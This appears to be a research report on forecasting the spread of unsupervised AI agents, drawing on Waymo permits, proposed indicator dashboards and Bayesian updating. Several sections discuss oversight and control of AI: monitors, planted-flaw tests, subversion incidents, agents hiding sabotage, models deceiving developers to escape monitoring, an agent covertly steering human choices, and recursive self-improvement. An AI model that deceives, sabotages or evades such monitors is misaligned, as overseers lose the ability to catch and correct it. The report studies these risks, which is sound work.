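Forecasters can use public permits to learn where driverless cars are likely to go next, long before the cars carry passengers there. A filing by Waymo shows that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved a larger driverless area, including San Diego and Sacramento, on 21 November 2025. Waymo then told CBS News that it expected its first San Diego riders in mid-2026. It still needed approval from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates paid rides. The commission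 gave its decision on Waymo's request in a letter on 14 August 2026, almost nine months after the DMV's approval (CPUC, 2026).

Permits are less useful for predicting whether or when a service will start. Nearly five years passed between Waymo's first driverless permit in California and approval for paid rides across San Francisco. Many companies never get that far. A paper from the California State Assembly counts 36 companies with permits to test with a driver and six with permits to test without one. Only three had ever received a permit to deploy cars without a human driver. Cruise, a former rival of Waymo, lost both of its driverless permits.

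The early part of the expected order fits Waymo better than it fits Claude Code. Waymo's employees took driverless rides in San Francisco more than a year before the company could charge the public for them across the city. Waymo also started with employees on freeways around Phoenix, in January 2024, and opened freeway rides to the public 22 months later. Staff go first partly because the company can choose them, brief them and collect their reports, and partly because the public would be less forgiving of an early failure.

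Incidents and restrictions followed public use. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* also describes earlier trouble with a blackout, flooded roads and school buses. In November 2026, three cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101, and another appeared to try to get around a highway patrol traffic break. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* places both events in the same week as the DMV's freeway order, which lasts until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem. A regulator that already controls a permit can therefore respond within days, while a court usually takes months.

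The order took effect on 11 November, but the DMV didn't announce it until 17 November, according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. It also affected places outside the DMV's authority. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo stopped freeway rides in every market that had them, and that this was its second halt of the year in California. Restrictions can reverse a rise in unsupervised use, so a forecaster shouldn't treat the sequence as one-way.

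California decided who could operate driverless cars years before it settled how to enforce traffic law against them. ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* (2026) explains that under the 2026 regulations, the cars can receive citations and officials can keep them out of an area during an emergency. A company whose cars ignore such a restriction may lose its permit or face new limits on it, according to Sierra Daily News. The regulations also set standards for remote staff.

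Another advantage of permits is regular data. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) reports more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025. Nearly half of them, 4.192 million, had no driver in the car, according to the Assembly's paper. This comes close to directly measuring the unsupervised share, at least for testing, and it covers every company with a permit. The DMV published the total in February 2026, when the oldest miles in it were almost 15 months old, but no comparable official figure exists for software agents.

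### Medicine, finance and customer service

Agents that diagnose or treat patients will probably follow Waymo's order, because errors can be fatal and regulators often have to approve a product before anyone sells it. In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised a system that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting the images. Published clinical evidence came first, then approval, then ordinary use. But hospital agents that book appointments or draft insurance forms usually need no medical approval, so experienced staff may start letting them work unsupervised long before their employer has a policy, as programmers did.

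The order in finance should depend on the task. Since 2010, American securities rules have required brokers to apply automated limits to orders before they reach an exchange, because trades happen too fast for people to check one by one. An agent that trades through a broker is therefore already subject to controls. In consumer payments, contracts and spending caps should appear first, then use, then disputes. Inside a bank, widespread use may come first for agents that prepare reports, since an employee can correct a report before it costs anyone money.

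Customer service could produce court cases unusually early. Companies need no permit to answer customers with AI, most mistakes cost little, and voice agents can't wait for human approval. Unsupervised use can therefore begin on the first day, without a long period of voluntary use. Each mistake also has an obvious victim, who can complain publicly or go to a small-claims tribunal. Jake Moffatt won a ruling against Air Canada before most companies had agents that could issue refunds. More disputes could arise as agents become able to change bookings and accounts, but companies may settle most of them because the amounts are small.

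These expectations are based on incentives and existing rules, not on a record of agents in each field. The explanation above would need to be revised if hospital agents began treating patients widely before regulators approved them, or if insurers acted first in customer service.

### The case against a general order

There may be too few independent cases to support any order. Most of the programming dates come from Anthropic and its customers. Several of the intrusions involved the same testing firm, and many insurers' exclusions come from one set of standard forms. Waymo adds another field, but it is only one company, and most of its restrictions come from one state. One executive's decision or one judge's timetable could therefore change the apparent pattern.

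Programming also dominates the evidence. The Decoder, a news site, summarised Anthropic's figures as showing that agents barely existed outside software development. Programmers are unusual customers because they understand the tools, can test the output automatically and can reverse most mistakes. The order in which the signposts appeared among them may therefore be due more to the nature of programming than to agents themselves.

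The most serious problem is that the signposts were easy to choose once their dates were known. Two reasonable ways to date the first five stages of the expected order show how much the choice matters:

| Stage | Earliest dated evidence | A prominent later change |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | August 2025 | May 2026 |
| Experienced customers | October 2025 | January 2026 |
| Changed default | August 2026 | August 2026 |
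| Incidents | July 2025 | July 2026 |
| Insurance and contracts | October 2024 | Late August 2026 |

The five stages form ten pairs, and with the earliest dates only three are in the expected order. Internal use probably began before the August 2025 data. If it began before October 2024, five pairs would fit, which is the average expected by chance. With the later dates, eight pairs fit. Someone who preferred the theory could choose the later dates in good faith, because prominent events are easier to find and seem more important.

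Even if eight of the ten pairs fit, the support would be weak, because a random ordering of the five stages would do at least that well about 12% of the time (14 of the 120 possible arrangements). Counting judgments on agents' mistakes would improve the score under either method, but only because there have been none yet.

The objection rules out using the full sequence as a timetable. It is weaker against narrower claims with a clear mechanism, such as that a required permit precedes legal operation or that a judgment follows the act it concerns. The claim that experienced users change their behavior before developers change the defaults falls in between, because it has a plausible mechanism but good dates from only one product. To test it fairly, a forecaster would have to choose the signposts for another product before its developer changed the default.

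## How a dashboard of indicators could support forecasts

Each new sign can raise or lower a forecaster's probability, even though the signs don't appear in a reliable enough order to serve as a timetable. For this to work, the forecaster has to decide which signs to follow, and what reading would count, before the data arrive. Two groups of researchers have proposed signs to track for AI research inside the companies that build the models, the field that outsiders find hardest to observe.

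### Fourteen metrics of automated research

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics that cover the share of research that AI does, how fast AI improves, and the "oversight gap", the difference between the oversight the work needs and the oversight it gets. The gap can widen even if staff check as much as before, because agents that produce more code or make riskier decisions need more checking.

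The table gives each metric's likely timing relative to a rise in unsupervised AI research.

| Metric | What it records | Likely timing | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research tests | How well AI does research tasks by itself | Leads | Developers and outside testers |
| Team comparisons | Results of AI alone, people alone and mixed teams | Leads | Whoever runs the trial |
| Sabotage drills | How often monitoring catches an AI told to sabotage research | May lead, since good results make it easier to drop human checks | Developers |
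| Misalignment tests | How often models deceive, cheat or sabotage in tests | Unclear | Developers and outside testers |
| Computing efficiency | How much less computing power a given result needs each year | Lags | Developers; outsiders can estimate it |
| Staff surveys | How much faster staff think AI makes them | Coincides | Developers |
| High-stakes decisions | AI's part in decisions such as launching a training run | Coincides | Developers |
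| Staff time | Time spent coding, directing agents and checking their work | Coincides | Developers |
| Defect reviews | Errors in AI's work, by how closely people checked it | Lags | Developers |
| Subversion incidents | Real attempts by AI to undermine research | Lags | Developers |
| Headcount | Number of researchers and the spread of their performance | Lags | Developers; partly public |
| Use of computing power | Split between training, internal agents, customers and other uses | Coincides | Developers; outsiders can estimate it |
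| Capital share | Computing costs as a share of research spending | Lags | Developers |
| Permission lists | What agents may do, and with how much human approval | Leads | Developers |

Chan and colleagues call the capability tests leading indicators and warn that many of their own metrics measure automation that has already happened. Whether the other metrics lead or lag is inferred from what each one records.

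A permission list is the closest equivalent to a building permit. It shows the level of human approval an agent needs for each kind of action, such as changing production code or starting a training run. Companies already have to decide this before they give agents access, so recording it should take little extra work. Practice can still differ from the list if managers grant exceptions easily or staff approve requests without reading them.

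The company would use software to classify the activity on researchers' screens, then report the median share of time spent on each kind of work. A shift from writing code to directing agents would be strong evidence of automation. The time researchers spend checking agents' output would show how much human attention that output gets, a figure neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has reported. The software would miss any thinking away from the computer, and some employees would probably object to the monitoring.

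For each subversion incident, the company would record the task, the model, how much autonomy the agent had, how staff caught the incident and how much harm it could have done. It would also judge whether the agent was pursuing a goal or had misunderstood its instructions. Agents may hide their attempts, so the true number could be much higher than the count.

Several metrics are ambiguous on their own. If a company spends $8 billion on computing for research and $2 billion on staff and everything else, its capital share is 80%. That share would rise if agents replaced researchers or if the company trained a larger model. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading the metrics together. They would worry, for example, if AI took a larger part in high-stakes decisions while the defects in its work increased. Even the full set could miss an important change. A company might automate nearly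 every task and still depend on people to choose research directions. Automating that last task could greatly speed up research while barely changing the metrics.

Developers hold most of the data, and some of it would help their competitors. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report sensitive figures, such as their use of computing power, to governments in confidence, perhaps with only industry totals made public. Forecasters outside government would then see the totals but not which company was moving fastest.

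### Planted flaws and reserved decisions

Pistillo and colleagues focus their proposal on review and decision-making because they think companies have already handed most of the execution of research to agents. They want the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a US government body, to develop their measures into a reporting standard.

Pistillo and colleagues' main test of review is to plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, among agents' real work and measure the share that neither the AI monitors nor the human reviewers catch. American airport security similarly projects images of fake weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. Apollo Research has tested the AI monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI this way, but Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the people who review what the monitors flag. Results would probably be too favourable,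 since people and models behave differently when they suspect a test.

Another measure is the time from an agent's harmful action to the remedy. It has three parts: the time until a monitor flags the action, the time until a person starts reviewing it, and the time that person takes to fix the problem. In one case that OpenAI disclosed, its monitoring flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run continued for another two and a half hours, so faster monitoring would have made little difference.

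The time to remedy should also lengthen when reviewers have too much to do. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and staff could review only 50 a week, as Anthropic's recent rate implies, clearing them would take almost two years. Staff would surely work faster in an emergency, but a growing delay would still be an early warning that people were losing track of what the agents were doing.

For decisions about research, Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report how automated each kind of task is and to flag any line of research in which AI leads every task. A company-wide average can hide this. If Claude leads 26% of the work, it could be leading about a quarter of the work on every project, or all of the work on about a quarter of the projects and none on the rest. Only in the second case could whole projects run with little human direction. Companies would also report how much computing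 power agents can use for experiments without asking permission.

Finally, companies would list the decisions that only people may make, such as approving a large training run, and report any that an agent made anyway. To test whether the people responsible scrutinise what they approve, companies would plant flawed proposals and count how many those people reject. This test is needed because, in a trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, people chose the option 86% of the time that their AI agent was secretly assigned to favour.

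The list of decisions reserved for humans and the agents' computing budgets should change before the amount of unsupervised work does, because both set what agents may do. Automation levels should change at the same time as unsupervised work, and breaches of the list can only come afterward. The planted-flaw results and the time to remedy are better suited to forecasting incidents, since they can show that oversight is weakening before any serious harm occurs. Developers hold all of these data too, though an outside tester could run the planted-flaw tests.

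### A dashboard from public data

A forecaster without access to company records could start with the six indicators in the table. Their thresholds and lead times are illustrative starting points, because no one has enough past cases to estimate them.

| Indicator and definition | Source and update interval | Threshold | Expected lead | Known bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon: length of task a model completes half the time | METR, after major model releases | Doubles in under three months, twice in a row | 6 to 18 months before wider unsupervised use | Test tasks are tidier than ordinary work |
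| AI-led research: share of Anthropic's research work at AL4 or above | Anthropic; monthly figures, published irregularly | 50% | 3 to 12 months before similar use in commercial programming | Claude does the rating, at one company |
| Default settings: how many of Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and GitHub Copilot start new users without manual approval | Release notes, checked monthly | Three of the four | Up to 6 months for new users, none for experienced ones | Users may change the setting |
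| Spending caps: default monthly amount an agent can spend with a payment card | Card issuers' published terms, checked quarterly | Tenfold rise at two issuers | 6 to 12 months before wider use in shopping | Customers may spend far less than the cap |
| Human review: transcripts people read per million at Anthropic | Anthropic's reports, about twice a year | Halves between reports | None; moves with internal use | Leaves out researchers watching their own agents |
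| Time to remedy: from an agent's harmful action to staff stopping it | OpenAI's published case reports, as they appear | Over an hour in most cases in a quarter | Up to 6 months before a serious incident | OpenAI chooses which cases to publish |

The last two rows measure oversight. The one-hour threshold is the sum of OpenAI's two 30-minute targets, one for raising an alert and one for responding to it. Anthropic staff currently review roughly 0.5 to 1 transcript per million. This rate would halve if the number of transcripts doubled and staff reviewed as many as before, so the forecaster should record both the number reviewed and the total.

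The dashboard leaves out the share of code that AI writes and the ratio of agent runtime to human working time. Both have attracted a lot of attention, but Pistillo and colleagues consider measures of this kind saturated or close to it. It also leaves out incident counts, which are hard to interpret without knowing how much work agents did, and court rulings, which usually come too late.

The indicators come from an independent evaluator, several developers and card issuers, so one company's decision can't move them all. Programming and AI research still dominate, because developers publish more about them than about other kinds of work. A forecaster interested in hospitals or banks would need different indicators.

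### How a reading changes a forecast

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that, by the end of 2027, Anthropic will report no human involvement in most of the tool calls it samples, up from 27% in its first study. The forecaster then learns that Claude leads more than half of Anthropic's research, and judges this three times as likely if the forecast event is going to happen as if it is not. These probabilities are illustrative.

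In 1,000 hypothetical situations like this one, the event is coming in 200. The sign appears in 60% of those 200 and in 20% of the other 800. A second sign, independent of the first, then appears at the same rates.

| | Event is coming | Event is not coming | Probability of the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any sign | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| After the first sign | 120 | 160 | 43% |
| After the second, independent sign | 72 | 32 | 69% |

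The same calculation is quicker with odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the sign if the event is coming, divided by the probability of seeing it if the event is not coming. A 20% probability is odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying those odds by a likelihood ratio of three gives 3 to 4, or 43%, and multiplying by three again gives 9 to 4, or 69%.

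The second step is valid only if the second sign provides new information. If it is a news report repeating Anthropic's figure, it adds nothing and the probability stays at 43%. In many cases, the two signs partly overlap. For example, one new model could raise both METR's time horizon and the share of research that Claude leads. If, once the first sign was known, the second were only 1.5 times as likely when the forecast was right as when it was wrong, the probability would rise to 53%.

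A missing sign is evidence too. With the rates above, the first sign is missing in 40% of cases where the event is coming and in 80% of the others, so its absence should lower the forecast from 20% to 11%. The forecaster also has to allow for the disclosure lag, because a sign may have appeared but not yet been made public.

The likelihood ratios are the weakest part of the method, because the forecaster mostly has to guess them and they have a large effect on the result. If each of the two independent signs were only 1.5 times more likely when the event was coming than when it was not, together they would raise the forecast to 36% instead of 69%. Forecasters should write down their ratios before they see the readings, because they can be tempted to call a sign strong once it supports what they already believe.

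### False alarms and revised data in economics

Even economic indicators with decades of data can mislead. The Conference Board's Leading Economic Index fell almost continuously from the spring of 2022 until early 2024. In April 2023 the Conference Board predicted a recession starting in the middle of that year, but the economy kept growing. The index met both conditions of the Conference Board's rule for a recession warning, which are a steep fall over six months and weakness in most of the components.

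A common explanation is that several of the index's components track manufacturing, while spending on services held up. An agent dashboard could fail similarly. If four of its six indicators concern programming and AI research, those four could all rise while bookkeepers and nurses supervise their agents as closely as before.

False alarms reduce the likelihood ratio even for an indicator that never misses. Suppose an indicator always appears before the event but also appears half the time when no event follows. It is then only twice as likely to appear when the event is coming as when it is not, so seeing it raises a 20% forecast to 33%.

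Revisions can also make an indicator look better than it was. In 1991, the economists Francis Diebold and Glenn Rudebusch tested how well an earlier version of the leading index predicted industrial production. Previous studies had used revised data, which forecasters would not have had at the time. Diebold and Rudebusch instead used the figures available at the time of each forecast, and the index performed substantially worse.

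Anyone testing an agent dashboard against past events should keep a dated copy of every figure as first published, and use only what was public on the day of the supposed forecast. Otherwise the indicator for AI-led research would seem to have given a warning in May 2026, even though its first reading wasn't public until September.

### Keeping the indicators useful

Some indicators stop being informative because they reach their limit. For example, Claude's share of the code Anthropic merges had passed 90% by November 2026 and can't rise much further, even if agents get much more freedom. The remedy is to add a replacement, such as how much computing power agents may use without asking, before the old indicator reaches its limit.

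Measures of volume have no upper limit, but a single project can distort them. According to Pistillo and colleagues, OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. If all the agents ran throughout, they used 110,000 eight-hour agent-workdays. That would greatly raise OpenAI's ratio of agent to human workdays even if staff supervised their other work exactly as before. A median across projects would be less affected by one large project.

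Changing an indicator's definition can make it jump when nothing else has changed, much as Claude Code's new default did for the share of sessions without manual approval. Companies can help by publishing the indicator under both the old and new definitions for a few months. If they don't, forecasters should start a new series and not join it to the old one.

Nearly all the figures on internal use come from companies with an interest in the result. Chan and colleagues think a company might understate automation to avoid government intervention, but one that wants to impress investors could overstate it. They suggest hiring outside organisations to collect some of the data by a standard method. METR's assessment of Anthropic shows that outsiders can get extensive access, but it doesn't show that they can publish everything they find.

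Companies may also change their behaviour to improve a published number. If regulators judged a company by its time to remedy, the company could set its monitors to flag fewer actions, or let AI close the flags. Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies separately report the flags that AI closes. Pairing the time to remedy with planted-flaw tests would also help, because a monitor set to flag fewer actions will usually miss more of the planted flaws. The tests would need to be unannounced and varied, or companies could train their monitors and staff to spot only the flaws that testers use.

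### What companies have to report

*California SB 53* (2025) is the law that comes closest to requiring such data. Its strictest duties apply to developers that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year and have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from using their models internally and from models that get around oversight. Catastrophic risks are those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

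These developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests, so outside forecasters can't use them. The law also doesn't prescribe any metrics, so a company could comply without reporting its automation levels, its agents' permissions or how much of the agents' work people review.

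Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it and state whether it involved internal use. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, so many of the 2026 intrusions probably would not qualify on that ground. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count without injuring anyone, but only if the deception occurs outside tests designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. From January 2027 the office must publish a yearly summary of incidents without naming companies. These summaries will be a useful new source, but too infrequent and too general to show a change within months.

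On 18 November 2026, California released recommendations from its Government Operations Agency for strengthening its AI safety framework. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists independent testing throughout development, wider incident reporting, emergency shutdown powers, the power to cap AI that designs its own successors, and transparency about automated AI research. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the agency recommended mandatory reporting similar to Anthropic's automation levels. If every large developer used the same task list and raters, and the state published the results, forecasters could compare companies for the first time.

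These recommendations are not yet law. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly on legislation after taking office in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). California's choices could affect other states, since SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois (Ziosi and colleagues, *Trust but Verify*, 2026). At the federal level, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, 2026).

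### When a number should lead to action

Better reporting would not settle how to respond to a high reading. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, object that the metrics proposed by Chan and colleagues are lagging proxies with no threshold for excessive risk. They similarly criticize Anthropic and OpenAI for publishing figures on automation without committing to limit it if they reach a particular level.

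Bodkin and colleagues propose testing whether staff understand the research they are responsible for. Independent auditors would pick a piece of research and ask the staff responsible to explain it without help from AI, much as in a thesis defence. If the staff couldn't, work on that piece would stop until they could. Repeated failures would suspend the team's permission to release its work.

The objection is a fair criticism of using the metrics as safety rules, but it matters less for forecasting. A forecaster can use a measure that has no danger level, as economists use building permits, if it changes the estimated odds of a later event. The "lagging" label is also too broad, because capability test results and permission lists can change before the amount of unsupervised work does.

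Audits of how well teams understand their agents' work would still require judgement, since someone has to decide how much understanding is enough. They also measure understanding rather than supervision. A team might be able to explain every part of a program that an agent wrote overnight with nobody watching, or might approve each step of an experiment it doesn't understand. The share of audits that teams pass would therefore be a valuable addition to the dashboard, but the dashboard would still need to measure who approves and watches the work.

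Companies and governments could still decide in advance how to respond if some of the indicators reach certain levels. For example, a developer could commit to running fewer agents whenever its median time to remedy stayed above an hour for a month. Any such limit would be partly arbitrary. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey in which one AI researcher warned that the more concrete a red line is, the less it captures the underlying risk. That is a reason to revise limits as evidence accumulates, and to choose them before a reading is high enough to make them burdensome.

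## What would show a rapid rather than a gradual shift

If agents eventually work alone in a field, the change could take months or decades. Employers, insurers and regulators can learn from mistakes during a slow change, but a fast one may be over before they respond.

### Speed and final level

In this report, a shift is *rapid* if the unsupervised share of agent work in a field rises from 10% to 50% in less than a year, and *gradual* if the same rise takes more than three years. These thresholds are somewhat arbitrary. A year is useful because business insurance usually renews annually, so a rapid shift could be over before an insurer reviews a policy. Three years allows several renewals and gives courts time to finish some cases. Below 10%, a few enthusiasts or classification errors could account for most of the figure. Above 50%, the pace increasingly depends on which tasks people refuse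 to hand over.

The speed of a shift is separate from the level it finally reaches. Suppose the unsupervised share in bookkeeping rises from 10% to 50% in eight months and then stops at 55%, because firms still want a person to approve tax returns. In hospital administration, the same rise takes 12 years, but the share goes on to reach 95%. The shift is rapid in bookkeeping and gradual in hospital administration, even though agents end up with more autonomy in hospitals. If a field levels off at 40%, a forecaster should record the shift as incomplete, not gradual.

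Anthropic's scenarios for AI research, as summarised by gentic.news, also depend on this distinction. In the scenario Anthropic considers likely, AI lets a 100-person company do the work of 10,000 or more while people still set the direction. That change could happen quickly yet stop well short of full autonomy. Anthropic treats AI that builds its own successors as a separate scenario, and considers a stall the least likely of the three.

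### Two projections from the same two readings

The nearest thing to a regular series is the share of Anthropic's research and development that Claude leads, according to Claude's own ratings of work records. The share was under 1% in February 2026, rounded to 1% here, and 26% in August. A straight line through those points adds the same number of percentage points every month:

- Monthly rise: (26 − 1) / 6 ≈ 4.17 points
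- December 2026: 26 + 4 × 4.17 ≈ 43%
- Time to reach 90%: (90 − 26) / 4.17 ≈ 15.4 months after August, or late 2027

A logistic curve is S-shaped. It rises slowly, speeds up and then flattens as it approaches 100%, as the adoption of new products often does. On this curve the odds (the share divided by the remainder) grow by the same factor every month:

- Odds in February: 1/99 ≈ 0.0101
- Odds in August: 26/74 ≈ 0.3514
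- Monthly factor: (0.3514 / 0.0101)^(1/6) ≈ 1.807
- December 2026: odds of 0.3514 × 1.807^4 ≈ 3.7, or 79%
- Time to reach 90%, which is odds of 9: about 5.5 months after August, or February 2027

| Month in 2026 | Straight line | Logistic curve | Anthropic's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| April | 9% | 3% | 3% |
| May | 14% | 6% | 12% |
| June | 18% | 10% | 14% |
| July | 22% | 16% | 22% |
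| October | 34% | 53% | None published |
| December | 43% | 79% | None published |

Both curves pass exactly through the two points, so those points can't show which curve is right. The months in between don't settle it, because the logistic curve fits March and April better and the straight line fits May to July better. The logistic projection is also sensitive to its starting point. If the February share was really 0.5%, the logistic curve gives 86% in December, while the straight line still gives 43%.

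Anthropic appears not to have published a reading for any month after August. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *Claude Rated "Lead" for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026) still used the August figure. The curves are almost 30 points apart by November, so a reading for that month would easily distinguish them, though the true path may follow neither. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting. He expects Claude to be leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and thinks nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year.

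The rise from 10% to 50% is fast on both curves, taking about ten months on the straight line and less than four on the logistic curve. But even a reading of 90% would not prove a rapid shift to unsupervised work, because people still supervise work at AL4. Growth at AL5, where Anthropic found no work in August, would be much stronger evidence.

Outsiders might also not learn of a fast rise until it was nearly over. On the logistic curve, Claude's share passes 10% in June and 50% in October, and Anthropic published figures only once in between. A change in trend can take even longer to establish. Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration in its index of model capabilities to April 2024, using data through December 2025.

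### Patterns that would tell them apart

Because no single series is good enough, a forecaster has to look for several patterns at once.

| What to compare | Rapid shift | Gradual shift |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use and public defaults | The gap shrinks with each new feature | The gap stays the same or grows |
| Stages | Customers start with unsupervised work | Customers approve each action first and loosen control over years |
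| Fields | Several pass 10% within months of one another | Programming moves alone |
| Sessions | Typical sessions change as well as the longest | Only the heaviest users change |
| Human review | Output outgrows review, and companies release it anyway | Output waits for a reviewer |
| Incidents | Work resumes within weeks or moves elsewhere | Restrictions last, and the unsupervised share falls |

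The only gap measured so far between internal use and a public default is for auto mode, which nearly all of Anthropic's staff were using at least a few weeks before it became the default for customers. Forecasters would need dates for two or three later features to see whether the gap is shrinking.

Some stages have already disappeared. People who started using Claude Code after August 2026 never had to approve each command, though they could choose to. This is weak evidence of a rapid shift in general, because mistakes in code are usually easy to undo. A much stronger sign would be banks letting agents move clients' money without first going through a period in which employees confirm each transfer.

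Forecasters should check each field separately, because growth in a total can speed up even when growth in each of its parts does not. Todd found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the combined rate moved toward Anthropic's as its share of the total grew. The overall unsupervised share could rise in the same way if programmers, who already supervise less, made up a larger share of agent use.

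The evidence on typical use is mixed. In Claude Code, the longest turns nearly doubled in length while the median barely changed, which fits a gradual shift. But at OpenAI, the median researcher used coding agents only modestly at the start of 2026 and every day by mid-August. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help researchers fix failing experiments, but attendance fell during the year and one team stopped holding them.

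Anthropic's reports on its customers also conflict. Anthropic (2026) observed in June that most use of Claude had been conversation a year earlier, but that sessions were increasingly long-running agent tasks. Yet Anthropic also found that by November 2025, *augmentation*, in which the user and the AI work together, was again more common than automation in Claude's chat app. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that augmentation had risen slightly more by February. Users may have moved the work they automate from the chat app to Claude Code, but that would not obviously explain why augmentation also rose in the API, which businesses use to build their own products.

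Human review was already holding up work at Anthropic by June, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Such a bottleneck is compatible with a rapid or a gradual shift, so forecasters should watch how companies deal with the backlog. If a company holds code back until someone has read it, releases can't grow faster than the reviewers' capacity. Letting another AI review the code removes that limit, but it also removes human supervision. The amount of code to review is growing outside AI companies too. By mid-2026 Claude Code was producing 2.6 million public commits (saved changes to code) a week on GitHub, 4.5% of the total.

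Reversals after incidents are evidence of a gradual shift only if they reduce total unsupervised work. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59% in the training workloads OpenAI analysed. Allocation to other models rose by 17%, which offset about 85% of the drop. OpenAI thinks researchers were probably switching to models the restrictions did not cover. California's ban on Waymo's freeway driving was closer to a real reversal, because the company could not use another kind of driverless car there instead.

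### Why the late signs may fail

In a rapid shift, insurers and courts could still be dealing with the previous generation of agents. Suppose the unsupervised share in a field passes 10% in January and 50% in October. An insurer renewed a customer's policy the previous December, after the customer reported that employees approved every payment, and won't ask again until the following December. In February, an agent pays the wrong supplier, which refuses to return the money. If the case takes as long as Moffatt's claim against Air Canada, the first ruling comes in May of the next year, seven months after the share passed 50%, and the developer may have replaced the agent several times by then.

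Courts are already ruling on older technology. The chatbot in Moffatt v. Air Canada predated ChatGPT, and the Ninth Circuit's ruling on Comet may not apply to newer agents that run on their developers' servers.

A lack of paid claims or judgments would therefore be about as likely in the first year of a rapid shift as in a gradual one, so it should barely change a forecast. This is an inference from past delays, and insurers have published too little about claims to test it. Companies and regulators that directly control access can react much sooner. Amazon blocked Meta's shopping assistant within weeks of its launch, and California's DMV restricted Waymo within days. Blocks and suspended permits would be better signs of a rapid shift than lawsuits.

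### The case for slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect AI to transform the economy and society "on the timescale of decades", as quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan separates the invention of new methods, innovation that turns them into products, and diffusion, in which people adopt the products and then adapt to them. Language models were an invention, and AI code editors an innovation built on them. A better model speeds up the first step, but companies still have to build a useful product, and customers have to reorganise their work around it. Factories, for example, took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings laid out for steam.

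Reliability is the part of this argument that bears most directly on unsupervised work. In February 2026 the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre at Harvard, described a new paper in which Kapoor, Narayanan and others propose measuring agents' reliability separately from their accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. Two agents that each complete 90% of their tasks get the same accuracy score, but they may need different amounts of supervision. If one always succeeds at nine kinds of task and always fails at the tenth, its owner can leave it alone with the nine. If the other fails at random one time in ten, someone has to check all its work.

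Events so far give the argument some support. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) admits that little about the world changed once computers could converse. In 2026, none of the six models that Epoch AI tried on its own office work met its standard for employees, and agents were still rare outside programming.

Programming is the hardest case for Narayanan and Kapoor's claim of gradual change, because programmers changed their habits within months. But the claim concerns the whole economy, so a rapid shift in one field would not refute it. Diffusion theory would also predict faster change in programming, because code is unusually easy to test and undo.

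### The case for speed

OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September 2026 it said it had made strong progress and, by its own measurements, had met an earlier target for an automated "research intern". The intern can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

The argument for a rapid shift is that AI able to do research can improve the next AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. This could lead to what Fortune (2026) calls an "intelligence explosion", in which AI advances too fast for people to control. Better models might also solve the reliability problems that slow AI's adoption in other fields.

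METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before is the best outside evidence that this process has begun. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) stresses that the estimate ranged from a factor of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, but it also reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk but had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The speed-up surprised some forecasters. Mowshowitz points out that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but allows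 that the estimates could be wrong or that companies could stop.

Kinniment and colleagues also found in November that the model capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly. Narayanan would reply that tests of models don't measure whether products are useful. That objection holds here, because a better test score doesn't by itself make an employer stop checking an agent's work.

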